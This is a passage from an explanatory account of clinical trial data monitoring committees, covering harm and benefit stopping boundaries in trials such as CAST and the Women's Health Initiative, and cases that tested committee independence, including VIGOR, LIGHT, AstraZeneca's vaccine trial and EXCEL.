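A looser line produces more false alarms. By the second look, a harmless drug has about a 1.4% chance of crossing a harm line at 2.41, and a 0.06% chance of crossing one at O'Brien–Fleming's height. An early excess of deaths can fade as a trial continues. In VALUE, the blood-pressure trial described earlier, an excess with a z of about 2.1 later almost vanished. In *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman describe a similar scare in HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in women with heart disease. Early on, more women on hormones had died of coronary disease, with a p-value of 0.02 (a z of about 2.3). The committee chose to continue,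 and by the end the relative hazard was 0.99.

A sponsor loses a product when a false alarm stops its trial, while patients suffer most when the committee misses a real danger. The sponsor therefore has an interest in a harm boundary that requires strong evidence to cross, and it should not choose that boundary alone.

Asymmetric boundaries seem less common than the arguments for them would suggest. DeMets and colleagues discuss nine trials that found evidence of harm, and most of them used symmetric boundaries. But these are hand-picked cases from one book, so they are weak evidence about trials in general.

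### A trial designed without a harm boundary

In the 1980s many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. These patients were about four times as likely to die as other survivors. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but nobody had shown that they saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), run by the same US institute that had funded the Coronary Drug Project, tested them along with a third drug, moricizine.

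DeMets and Friedman describe the trial's design in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Every patient first tried one or more of the drugs. Those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 patients, and the main endpoint was sudden death.

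They also planned a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for a benefit. They reasoned that proving harm was not the aim of the trial, and that no monitoring committee would let it run until harm reached the usual standard of proof. The committee disagreed at its first meeting, in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. It cut the permitted error for benefit to 2.5%, because a one-sided test at 5% needs a z of only 1.645 and the committee saw no reason for an easier standard. It also added a boundary for harm, symmetric with the one for benefit, and made it advisory so that members could use their judgment.

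The committee saw its first results in September 1988, with the arms labelled X and Y. They showed 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y. The square-root approximation gives a z of about 3.4. But 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected by the end, and the trial was meant to study long-term use. The committee decided to take no action, not to ask which arm was which, and to meet again in six months.

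X was the placebo. DeMets and Friedman note that 3 deaths against 19 had crossed the harm boundary, but the hospitals had not yet reported all the deaths. A complete count for that date would have been 10 against 22, which was worrying but did not cross the boundary. If the committee had stopped the trial in September, the evidence for stopping would have weakened within weeks.

The coordinating centre, which checked the results monthly, warned the institute in January 1989 that the difference had grown. On a conference call on 2 March, the committee learned which arm was which. It asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and to search every site for unreported deaths. When the committee met in April, the results had crossed the harm boundary. Patients on encainide or flecainide had suffered 33 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests, against 9 in the drugs' placebo groups, and 56 deaths from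 any cause, against 22. *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, gives a relative risk of death of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The committee recommended stopping both drugs. About 14% of the 300 sudden deaths that the trial's planners then expected had occurred by that point.

CAST is strong evidence that a trial needs a boundary for harm, even if almost everyone expects the treatment to help. It doesn't show that this boundary should be looser than the one for benefit, since the two were symmetric in CAST. DeMets and Friedman even see an advantage in waiting for convincing evidence, because if the committee had stopped the trial on weaker evidence, doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs and more patients would have died.

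The trial continued with moricizine alone, now with an asymmetric harm boundary. The investigators also added a placebo group to the first two weeks, when patients first took the drug. In April 1991 the committee found 12 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo in those two weeks. The difference had not crossed the boundary, so the committee continued the trial but brought its next meeting forward to July. By then the count was 15 to 3, which was statistically significant even after adjustment for repeated analyses. The chance that the main part of the trial would still show a benefit had fallen below 10%, and the committee recommended stopping.

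### Eight outcomes and a global index

In CAST one outcome mattered most. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) hormone trial was harder to monitor, because its designers expected hormones to prevent some diseases and cause others. Beginning in 1993, the trial assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or to placebo, with a planned average follow-up of 8.5 years. The designers' main hope was that hormones would reduce coronary heart disease, and their main fear was that hormones would increase breast cancer.

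Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007) explain in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* how the monitoring plan was developed. The statisticians invented several sets of interim results, some with more benefit than expected and some with more harm, and asked each committee member whether to stop the trial. The statisticians then wrote boundaries that matched the answers.

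The plan had 15 half-yearly looks at the data, with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. Only heart disease could trigger a stop for benefit, with a 2.5% chance of a false positive. The permitted error for breast cancer harm was twice as large, 5%, because the designers wanted to protect the participants, who were healthy volunteers, from the risks of research. In NIH's *NHLBI Stops Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin* (2002), Garnet Anderson, who led the analysis, said of breast cancer, "We set the bar lower to monitor for it." Seven other outcomes also had harm boundaries and shared a separate 5% error allowance, because with so many outcomes, one could easily cross a loose boundary by chance.

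The statisticians also calculated a global index, which counted whichever of the eight events each woman had first. Even after one disease crossed its boundary, the committee would consider stopping for harm only if the index had a z below −1, and for benefit only if the index crossed a stricter boundary of its own. The committee would therefore not stop the trial over one disease if the hormones were preventing enough of the others.

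The tenth look used data up to the end of February 2002. A negative z means harm. The figures come from Anderson and colleagues.

| Outcome | Hormones | Placebo | z | Harm boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | −3.19 | −2.32 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | −2.33 | −3.25 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 66 | 31 | −2.17 | −3.25 |
| Coronary heart disease | 160 | 119 | −1.23 | −3.25 |
| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | +1.89 | −3.25 |
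| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | +2.73 | −3.25 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | −1.62 | −1.00 |

The breast cancer result had crossed its boundary, and the index supported a finding of overall harm. The statisticians added two more months of data to check, and the breast cancer z-score weakened to −2.92 but was still past the boundary. On 31 May the committee recommended stopping the trial about three years early, and the institute's director accepted the recommendation.

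Breast cancer would have crossed the harm boundary at the tenth look even if that boundary had been as strict as the one for a heart benefit, which was 2.68, so the looser boundary was not what stopped the trial. The weighting of events mattered more. The designers had assumed that hormones take years to affect disease, so the z values in the table give less weight to events soon after a woman joined, over the first three years for heart disease and the first ten for cancer. Without the weights, the z for breast cancer is only −2.05, which would not have crossed the harm boundary, and the z for heart disease goes from −1.23 to −2.09. The weights had partly hidden an unexpected early increase in heart disease.

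The committee noticed this before any disease crossed its boundary. In 1998 HERS reported more heart disease in the first year of treatment, and the WHI's own interim data looked similar. The committee asked for unweighted figures alongside the weighted ones. In 2000 and again in 2001 it recommended that the trial continue, but had participants told that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased.

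Publishing a different statistic from the one used to stop the trial later led to doubts about the result. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported 166 breast cancers on hormones and 124 on placebo. The unweighted hazard ratio was 1.26, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.59. Because the interval touched 1, some critics doubted the finding that had ended the trial. The absolute increase was also small, at 8 extra breast cancers per 10,000 women per year, and total deaths hardly differed. But for healthy women taking hormones to prevent disease, a small net harm was reason enough to stop.

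### What the boundaries can't settle

The most common objection to stopping a trial early for benefit is that it exaggerates the benefit. A committee stops a trial when the result is unusually good, and part of such a result is usually luck. In the trial with 250 planned deaths, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary allows a stop at the second look only if the deaths split at least 67 to 33 in the drug's favor. Any trial stopped at that look will therefore show that the drug at least halved deaths, even if the true reduction is a quarter.

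*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically report a reduction of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule did not reduce it.

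Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself. If lucky trials stop early, the trials that run to completion are on average slightly unlucky and understate the effect, so the true exaggeration is probably smaller than 0.71 suggests. It still seems large enough to justify a strict boundary for early benefit, especially when few events have occurred. At the fourth look, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary allows stopping at an apparent reduction of 29%, which leaves much less room for exaggeration.

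Trials stopped for harm also exaggerate the effect. The relative risk of 2.5 in CAST may well be too high, and the WHI's breast cancer result shrank from −3.19 to −2.92, as one would expect after an extreme value. But the exaggeration matters less here, because a committee deciding whether to protect its patients mainly needs to know whether the drug is harmful on balance, and it can often decide that without knowing exactly how harmful the drug is.

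A harder objection is that a boundary needs an outcome named in advance, and the worst harms may be ones that nobody thought of. A committee can't simply apply a 5% test to everything it sees, because if it checks 20 independent side effects of a harmless drug, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The WHI plan included "death from other causes" as a catch-all, but this covers only unexpected harms that are fatal. For other unexpected harms, Wittes and Schactman suggest that the committee treat an excess as a hypothesis and use the rest of the trial to test it. The committee can also request better data first. Wittes and Schactman describe an invented open-label cancer trial, similar to real ones, in which more patients seemed to be dying on the new treatment. The committee asked the investigators to find out whether each patient was alive on a particular date, without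 explaining why. The new data showed that more patients had died in the control arm, where doctors had been following them less closely.

Experienced committees treat boundaries as guides. In the preface to *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (2006), DeMets, Furberg and Friedman conclude from 29 case studies that no rule or algorithm can replace a committee's judgment. A sceptic might reply that a boundary offers little protection against a biased committee if the committee can ignore it.

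A committee should treat the boundary for benefit as close to binding, because stopping before the result crosses it raises the chance that a useless drug reaches patients. The committee can safely have more discretion over the boundary for harm, since stopping early for harm cannot create a false claim of benefit, though it may end the development of a good drug. A boundary written down in advance is useful even when the committee departs from it, because others can see the departure and ask for reasons. Anderson and colleagues add that a formal plan may keep people with strong beliefs or special interests from distorting the findings.

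In the WHI's other hormone trial, which tested estrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, the boundaries did not settle whether to stop. By late 2003 there had been 144 strokes on estrogen and 106 on placebo, giving a z of −2.54, which had not reached the boundary of −2.79. Hip fractures were down by almost half, heart disease was unchanged, and the global index stood at 623 events in each arm. The committee could not agree on whether to continue. The institute appointed a second group to review the results and stopped the trial in February 2004, although no outcome had crossed its boundary.

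## Trials in which a committee's independence was tested

Staff from the government institute that ended the WHI's estrogen trial attended the monitoring committee's meetings. According to Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, they saw the interim data, took a full part in the discussion and would not let the members discuss their recommendations alone. Although the institute had no product to sell, it sometimes pressed the committee about what to recommend. Many outside experts depend on the government for research money, and Ellenberg thinks they may be reluctant to keep arguing with it. The institute has since changed its policy to allow sessions without its staff.

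Most of what is known about how committees behave under pressure comes from stories like this, which are a biased sample. Snowdon, Elbourne and colleagues (2015), in *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC*, note that researchers seldom get to study deliberations because members discuss unblinded results in confidence. When a committee gives sound advice and the sponsor takes it, the public record may be little more than a sentence in the final paper. The public hears about the other cases, usually through a leak, a lawsuit or an angry regulator. Some failures probably stay hidden too. Ellenberg could not cite any lawsuits against committee members because the ones that colleagues had worked on all ended in confidential settlements.

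Nobody can estimate a failure rate from the cases below. DeMets wrote in 2013 that the committees had succeeded for four decades, but that is an experienced insider's judgment, not a count. Case histories are more useful for showing how a safeguard failed and whether the rules already required it.

### A chair with shares in the sponsor

VIGOR compared Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older one, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck hoped to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, and *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, reports that it roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. With about 4,000 patients in each arm, that is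 roughly 20 heart attacks against 4.

In June 2006, National Public Radio (NPR) published an investigation that drew on Merck's documents and revealed what the five-member monitoring committee had seen. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a blog post, quotes the investigation at length. As the trial went on, the committee saw a widening gap in heart problems between the arms. At its last meeting, in December 1999, it decided that the problems were not serious enough to stop the trial but that Merck should analyse them as soon as possible. Merck replied that it wanted to wait, but the committee's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted. Merck then offered to analyse the heart problems reported up to a date one month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed.

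Because of that date, Merck left three of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib out of the trial's main publication. The omission made the drug look safer, but the published data still pointed to a risk. If the naproxen count stayed at about 4, the published comparison was 17 to 4, which gives a z of about 2.8 by the square-root approximation.

NPR also reported that Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair. Soon after agreeing to the cut-off date, while some patients were still taking their pills, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. A second member told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the committee, then checked his records and found that he had, in the summer of 1999. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Weinblatt said that he had exercised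 independent medical judgment throughout and that the committee had finished its task before he took the contract. Merck's lawyer said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion.

It is much harder to show that any of this changed the decision. The committee told NPR that it could not tell whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks, naproxen was preventing them, or both. VIGOR had no placebo arm, so its data could not show which explanation was right. Three outside experts nevertheless told NPR that the committee should have stopped the trial. One of them, Curt Furberg, said there was no good evidence that naproxen protects the heart.

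The committee's uncertainty mattered a lot for future patients but less for those in the trial, because rofecoxib was worse for their hearts under either explanation. But rofecoxib was also sparing some of them serious bleeding, and a committee with no ties to Merck might have weighed the two effects and let the trial finish. Ellenberg thinks a member's shares do not necessarily influence a decision, but nobody can ever prove whether they did, which is a good reason to keep shareholders off these committees. VIGOR's members may have made a defensible decision, but after 2006 they could not convince anyone of that.

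Merck gave the results to the FDA in June 2000. Warnings about heart attack and stroke went on the label in April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale until September 2004. Berman (2021) argues from internal emails that Merck's scientists knew of the risk while the company was promoting the drug. A later pooled analysis of rofecoxib trials put the increase in cardiovascular events and deaths at 35% by June 2001, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*. The monitoring committee was responsible for only the first few months of that history, and stopping VIGOR early would not by itself have taken the drug off the market.

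### Advice that sponsors followed

Another monitoring committee did prompt the withdrawal of rofecoxib, during a trial in which Merck was testing whether the drug prevented colon polyps, this time against placebo. The committee found a statistically significant excess of cardiovascular events and recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug from sale on 30 September 2004 (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*). The excess was 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients without a history of heart disease, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, which also estimates that more than 80 million people had used the drug by then.

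The drug and the company were the same as in VIGOR, but this trial had a placebo arm, which is a simpler explanation for the different outcome than a more independent committee. An excess over placebo cannot be due to a protective effect of the comparison drug, so the committee and Merck had no innocent explanation for it. A committee's freedom to act depends partly on the trial's design, which the sponsor chooses before the committee meets.

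In January 2011, Merck again followed the advice of a committee, this one overseeing two large trials of vorapaxar, a drug against blood clots. NEJM's *Merck's Thrombin Receptor Antagonist Suffers Major Setback* (2011) reports that, on the committee's recommendations, the trials' leaders stopped the drug in one trial and closed that trial out, and curtailed the other without ending it. The committee could not have given such advice if it had judged only "safe" or "unsafe".

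Later that year, the results of ALTITUDE had effects beyond the trial itself. The trial tested adding aliskiren, a blood-pressure drug, to a standard drug that acts on the same hormone system, in 8,561 patients with diabetes who also had kidney disease, cardiovascular disease or both. The combination had looked promising in an earlier trial of 599 patients, where it reduced the amount of protein leaking into the urine, a sign of kidney damage, according to *Renin Inhibition with Aliskiren*. *New Developments in the Pharmacological Treatment of Hypertension* reports that it also greatly reduced this leakage in ALTITUDE. Yet almost every outcome the combination was meant to prevent became more common, including strokes, heart attacks and kidney failure.

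Heart and kidney events in ALTITUDE rose by only 7% overall, driven mainly by a 25% rise in strokes and resuscitated cardiac arrests. *Aliskiren Effect on Plaque Progression in Established Atherosclerosis* reports these figures and describes a much smaller aliskiren trial in Ohio. ALTITUDE ended early, and in December 2011 the sponsor stopped the Ohio trial as well because of ALTITUDE's results. The 63 patients still taking part came in for a final visit and a scan. The sponsor stopped both trials of its own product without a public leak forcing it to.

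A trial can also be stopped without enough care. ADAPT, a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs for preventing Alzheimer's disease, ended soon after the news about rofecoxib and a similar drug. Nissen argues that it ended without the rigorous procedures such a decision needs, and left data on heart risk that nobody can interpret reliably.

Much of a committee's work is routine. OPTION is a recent trial of a clot-dissolving drug given later than usual after a stroke. Its data monitoring committee was to review safety after 100, 200 and 300 patients, and efficacy once, after 284. Patients enrolled so quickly that by June 2025 the later reviews no longer served a purpose. On the committee's recommendation, the steering committee cancelled the efficacy analysis and the third safety review, according to *A multicenter, prospective, randomized, open-label, blinded endpoint trial of intravenous thrombolysis*.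 Since nobody had compared efficacy between the arms, the trial had used none of its permitted false-positive error, and the threshold for the final analysis did not change. The case is well documented, but it did little to test the committee's independence because nobody seems to have wanted a different answer.

### A patent application with the interim results in it

The LIGHT trial collapsed even though its monitoring committee did its job. It tested Contrave, a weight-loss drug that combines naltrexone and bupropion, made by a small company called Orexigen. The FDA worried about small increases in blood pressure and heart rate, and wanted a trial that could rule out serious harm to the heart. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan. The investigators randomised 8,910 overweight or obese patients to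 the drug or placebo and counted cardiovascular deaths, strokes and heart attacks. After about 87 events, the company could seek approval if the upper end of the confidence interval for the hazard ratio was below 2.0. The trial would then continue, still blinded, to 378 events, when the upper end had to be below 1.4.

This two-step plan had a weakness, because somebody at Orexigen had to see the interim results to apply for approval while the trial was still running. The company agreed to show those results only to the few employees who needed them for the application.

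The first results, in November 2013, were surprisingly good, with 35 events on the drug and 59 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.59, with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.90, so the drug easily passed the test for harm. The evidence of benefit was weak, because the z-score was about 2.5 and the spending function that approximates O'Brien–Fleming would require about 4.3 at a quarter of the planned events. The committee recommended giving the results to regulators and a small team at the company, and keeping them otherwise confidential while the trial continued. According to a 2018 paper by Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets, more than 100 people then saw the results, including Orexigen's board of directors. The FDA approved the drug in 2014 but told the company to run a new heart trial.

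*Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (Tashima, 2018), a federal appeals court's opinion in a suit by the company's investors, describes what happened next. Its account comes from the investors' allegations, which no court had yet tested. In June 2014 the FDA reminded two executives that the early results were highly uncertain and likely to change. Less than a month later, one of them filed a patent application containing those results. Such applications are confidential at first, but Orexigen later asked the patent office to publish this one. It appeared on 3 March 2015, along with a company filing to the securities regulator that described the results. The share price rose from $5.79 to $7.64 in a day.

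On that same day the monitoring committee was looking at the second interim analysis. The counts come from Fleming and from Nissen and colleagues.

| Period | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 23 November 2013 | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| 23 November 2013 to 3 March 2015 | 55 | 43 | 1.29 |
| Both periods together | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |
| All events in the final report | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

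The committee therefore knew, while investors were buying the shares, that the apparent benefit had reversed. The combined results had crossed no boundary for benefit or harm, so it again recommended continuing the trial in confidence. But on 26 March, according to the complaint, the steering committee, led by the cardiologist Steven Nissen, told Orexigen that the benefit had disappeared and voted unanimously to halt the trial because of the disclosure. On 8 May an Orexigen executive told investors that the study was continuing. Four days later Nissen announced that it had halted and that the newer results did not suggest a benefit.

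In a later ruling, the appeals court held that the investors had plausibly alleged that both the March filing and the May statements were misleading, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The court let these parts of the case proceed but did not find that the company had lied.

Most of the published account comes from the people who oversaw the trial. Fleming chaired the monitoring committee, and he and Nissen had originally proposed approving drugs on early results from heart trials, according to NEJM (2015). They therefore had some reason to blame the sponsor's conduct rather than the design. But the event counts and the date of the company's filing do not depend on anyone's motives. Fleming says securities rules did not require the disclosure.

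The breach affected patients most. Nearly 9,000 people had joined a trial that could no longer show whether the drug raised their risk by less than 40%. An editorial on the trial, quoted by AJMC, warned that if companies keep breaching confidentiality, the FDA may have to demand complete safety trials before approving a drug. That would remove the danger of such a breach, but it would also delay companies that would have kept their results confidential.

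### A press release that only the board could check

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a trial in the United States, Chile and Peru. The figure was based on 141 cases among 32,449 participants, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. That night the trial's monitoring board told the company, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and another federal agency that the announcement might include outdated information and so give an incomplete picture of efficacy. NIAID made the complaint public shortly after midnight.

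ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reports that the board, which had seen newer data, put efficacy at 69 to 74% in a letter obtained by *The New York Times*. The company had announced 79%, which means that vaccinated people fell ill at 21% of the rate in the placebo group. With the board's estimate, they fell ill at 26 to 31% of that rate, so the risk that remained after vaccination was about a quarter to a half higher than the company's announcement implied.

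AstraZeneca replied within hours that its number came from an interim analysis specified in the trial's plan, with a cut-off of 17 February, and that a preliminary look at the fuller data had given consistent results (HCPLive, *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim*, 2021). It agreed to share its latest data with the board. Reporting a planned analysis at its planned cut-off is normally good practice, and a company that chose its own cut-off after seeing the data would deserve more suspicion. But this defence doesn't answer the board's objection, because the cut-off was almost five weeks old when AstraZeneca issued the press release, and the board thought the newer cases gave a lower figure. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIAID, still said it was in all likelihood a very good vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*.

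Nobody else could have made this correction so quickly, because only people with access to the later cases could tell that the reported result was already doubtful. A scientist reading the press release would have seen a large trial, a planned analysis and a respectable number of cases.

The board could also complain to a public agency with the power to publish, without asking the company, because it sat within NIAID while remaining independent of it (WKAR, *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board*, 2021). Members of an ordinary company committee usually can't do this. Fleming points out that their confidentiality agreements tend to stay in force long after a trial ends, and that a member who contradicts the sponsor in public risks a lawsuit. Readers may even assume that members thanked in the published paper agree with it.

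### A warning about deaths after the last operation

EXCEL compared stents with bypass surgery in patients with a blockage in the left main coronary artery, which supplies much of the heart. The stent maker Abbott paid for the trial, but academic researchers led it and handled the data. They randomised 1,905 patients, 948 to stents and 957 to surgery. After three years, 15.4% of the stent group and 14.7% of the surgery group had died or had a stroke or heart attack, the trial's combined main outcome, according to *NOBLE and EXCEL*.

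The monitoring committee's reports included follow-up beyond three years, because the earliest patients had enrolled in 2010. *Is the tide turning on the ‘grubby’ affair of EXCEL*, a Medscape investigation republished in The Hospitalist, describes a March 2016 report in which the survival curves separated after the third year, with more deaths among patients with stents. By September, the committee's members wanted other doctors to know, especially the experts then rewriting the European treatment guidelines. In October, the investigators published their results with every patient's follow-up cut off at three years.

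A year later the committee's chair, Lars Wallentin, asked the lead investigator, Gregg Stone, for an updated analysis of deaths with no time limit. He warned that people might later suspect the researchers of withholding what they knew about mortality. A month later the investigators declined, saying that the trial was too small to measure mortality reliably and that they would release the data at four years. Wallentin deferred to them. Stone presented the four-year results in September 2018, three weeks after the guidelines had come out. They showed that 10.3% of patients with stents had died, compared with 7.4% after surgery. The exchange became public when somebody leaked emails to the BBC, which reported on them in *Heart doctors 'held back stent death data'*.

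The investigators had already defended themselves in a long reply (EXCEL leadership, 2019). They wrote that the monitoring committee had met often, seen unblinded data, and recommended each time that the trial continue unchanged. They also said they had passed on the committee's safety concerns by presenting results, including deaths, at three, four and five years. An independent adjudication committee attributed most of the excess deaths to cancer and infection years after the procedure, and it is hard to see how surgery would prevent those.

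The statistical part of this reply is strong. The difference in deaths at five years was 3.1 percentage points (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1), but death was one of about 35 secondary outcomes, some of which would look significant by chance. NOBLE, a similar trial, found little difference in total deaths (hazard ratio 1.08, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.59), according to *Beyond CABG vs. PCI*. The difference the committee was watching may well have been partly due to chance.

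The point about continuing unchanged is much weaker, because recruitment had ended in March 2014 and the patients already had their stents or grafts. Stopping the trial could not have helped them and would only have ended the follow-up that was revealing the deaths, so a committee would recommend continuing however worried it was. The committee wanted the figures published, which is not one of the usual options of continuing, changing or stopping a trial. A small and uncertain difference also does not justify keeping the figures from guideline writers, who are used to weighing uncertain evidence and could have read the caveats.

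Abbott said that independent research organisations had carried out the whole study, and that it had been designed for three years of follow-up. But the company's chief medical officer co-authored the main papers and received a copy of the refusal to Wallentin. All four lead investigators declared payments from stent makers, either to themselves or to their institutions.

EXCEL also led to a dispute over what counts as a heart attack, which no monitoring committee could have resolved. The investigators' definition relied almost entirely on a blood marker, with the same threshold after stenting and surgery. David Taggart, the surgeon who chaired the trial's surgical committee, thought this was unfair to surgery, which releases more of the marker because surgeons handle the heart. He removed his name from the five-year paper, mainly because of how it presented the deaths. He also accused his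 colleagues of changing the definition during the trial, but later withdrew the accusation. The investigators later used a more common definition and counted 141 events with stents and 102 with surgery, but they argued that their own definition predicted death better. The European surgeons' association withdrew its support for the guidelines on stents in this artery, and in October 2020 it and the European cardiology society agreed to review them.

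### Four kinds of failure

These cases went wrong in different places, and the remedy for one would have done little for the others.

| Failure | Clearest case | How outsiders found out | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members have ties to the sponsor | VIGOR | NPR obtained company documents | Stricter selection, and closed sessions without the sponsor |
| Interim results spread inside the sponsor | LIGHT | The company published them | Enforced limits on access, or no early disclosure |
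| Those in charge ignore or delay advice | EXCEL | Somebody leaked emails | A route to people outside the trial |
| Public statements mislead, and only the committee can tell | AstraZeneca's vaccine trial | A public agency relayed the board's complaint | The board already had such a route |

Conflict rules deal best with the first kind, and current guidance would probably exclude a chair with a shareholding like that of VIGOR's chair. It would less clearly prevent the consulting contract, because the FDA asks about a member's ongoing financial relationships and the contract began after the committee's last formal meeting. A company can reward a helpful chair later without promising anything in advance, so a rule would have to cover some period after the committee's work ends.

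LIGHT belongs in two rows because it began as a leak and became a misleading public claim. The monitoring committee could recognise that the claim was misleading but had no way to correct it. The steering committee's chair corrected it more than two months after the filing. In the vaccine trial, the correction took less than a day. Both committees seem to have understood their data equally well, but the vaccine trial's correction came faster because its board answered to an agency that wanted to hear from it and that was itself free to speak.

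Most company committees have no such agency to support them. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets therefore suggest a mediator whom both the sponsor and the committee would accept as impartial. The mediator would hear both sides and give an opinion on what the public should know. A trade association, a scientific academy or a professional society could run the process. They expect sponsors to agree to protect their reputations. That might have worked in EXCEL, where both sides were academics who cared what their colleagues thought. It seems less likely to work with a small company whose future depends on one drug, unless the company has to agree to mediation before the trial starts, when it doesn't yet know what it might want to hide.

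## What surveys and document audits show about members, charters and secrecy

In VIGOR, the committee's chair owned shares in the sponsor, and one of the sponsor's employees wrote the minutes. Researchers have tried to find out how common such arrangements are by counting committees in published reports, questioning members and sponsors, and reading charters. All of them were hampered because sponsors and members keep most of the records private.

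### How many trials have a committee

The most thorough early study came from DAMOCLES, a British project funded by the National Health Service's research programme. In *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*, Grant, Altman and colleagues (2005) reviewed 662 reports of randomised trials published in 2000 and found a monitoring committee in 18% of them. Of the trials with at least 1,000 participants, 60% had one, compared with 6% of those with fewer than 100. In general medical journals, the share rose from 10% in 1990 to 25% in 2000.

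In a later count of trials published in 2010, 39% overall had a committee. Jonathan Seltzer presented that figure at CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015). He also presented US trial registry data for 2007 to 2013, in which 25% of 8,823 company trials in phases II and III had a committee, compared with 50% of 5,377 trials with other sponsors.

Some US government funders require committees in trials where the FDA does not, and some companies have internal safety groups that do part of the same work, so the gap is not good evidence that companies are careless. In the registry, 21% of trials with a committee ended early, against 12% of those without. Sponsors tend to appoint committees to riskier trials, so the committees may have had little to do with the difference. Some people in CTTI's focus groups thought sponsors overuse committees, because committees rarely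 cause a trial to change.

### What published reports leave out

A small check by DAMOCLES, which contacted investigators, suggests that published reports are usually right about whether a trial had a committee. Of 24 trials whose reports mentioned no committee, one did have one. Of seven trials whose reports mentioned a committee, one had only a looser monitoring group.

Trial reports that mention a data monitoring committee often don't describe what kind it was. Among the 120 reports from 2000 that mentioned one, 60% gave the number of members and 36% called the committee independent, usually without defining the word. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* (2009) covered trials in children and found 16 different names for the committees. The word "independent" appeared in 27 of 89 cases.

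Whether a committee member counts as independent depends on the definition. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, describes independent members as people who take no part in running the trial and cannot be unfairly influenced by anyone involved in it. When DAMOCLES asked investigators on trials funded by Britain's Medical Research Council to define independence, the only definition anyone offered was that members should not be recruiting patients to the trial. Under that definition, the chair of VIGOR's monitoring committee could have counted as independent despite owning Merck shares.

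Reports often omit the stopping boundary too. In the general journals, 45% of the relevant reports in 1990 and 56% in 2000 did not give the statistical method for interim analyses. The share rose even though CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, came out between those years and covers stopping rules. Readers also cannot always tell who received the committee's advice. *A cohort examination to establish reporting of the remit and function* (2017) found that only 144 of 264 trial reports mentioned a steering committee.

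### Who serves, and on what terms

In late 2014, CTTI surveyed 76 committee members, 52 people who organise committees for sponsors and 15 representatives of the centres that prepare the statistical reports. The survey has no response rate because CTTI sent it to its own members, personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, let people forward it, and had no record of how many saw it. Forty-two people joined focus groups, either because they volunteered in the survey or because the project team recommended them.

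Sponsors seem to recruit from a small circle. Three quarters of the members had heard about a committee directly from the sponsor, and two thirds of the organisers looked for people who had served before. Only 6 of 72 members had any formal training. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* (2024), which interviewed 22 experienced members on several continents, similarly reports that many found the recruitment process somewhat exclusive and only one had specific training.

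A member who hopes for another invitation has a reason not to annoy the sponsor. But Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues (2017) say in *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* that there are too few qualified people to meet demand, so a respected member who upsets one company can probably find work with another.

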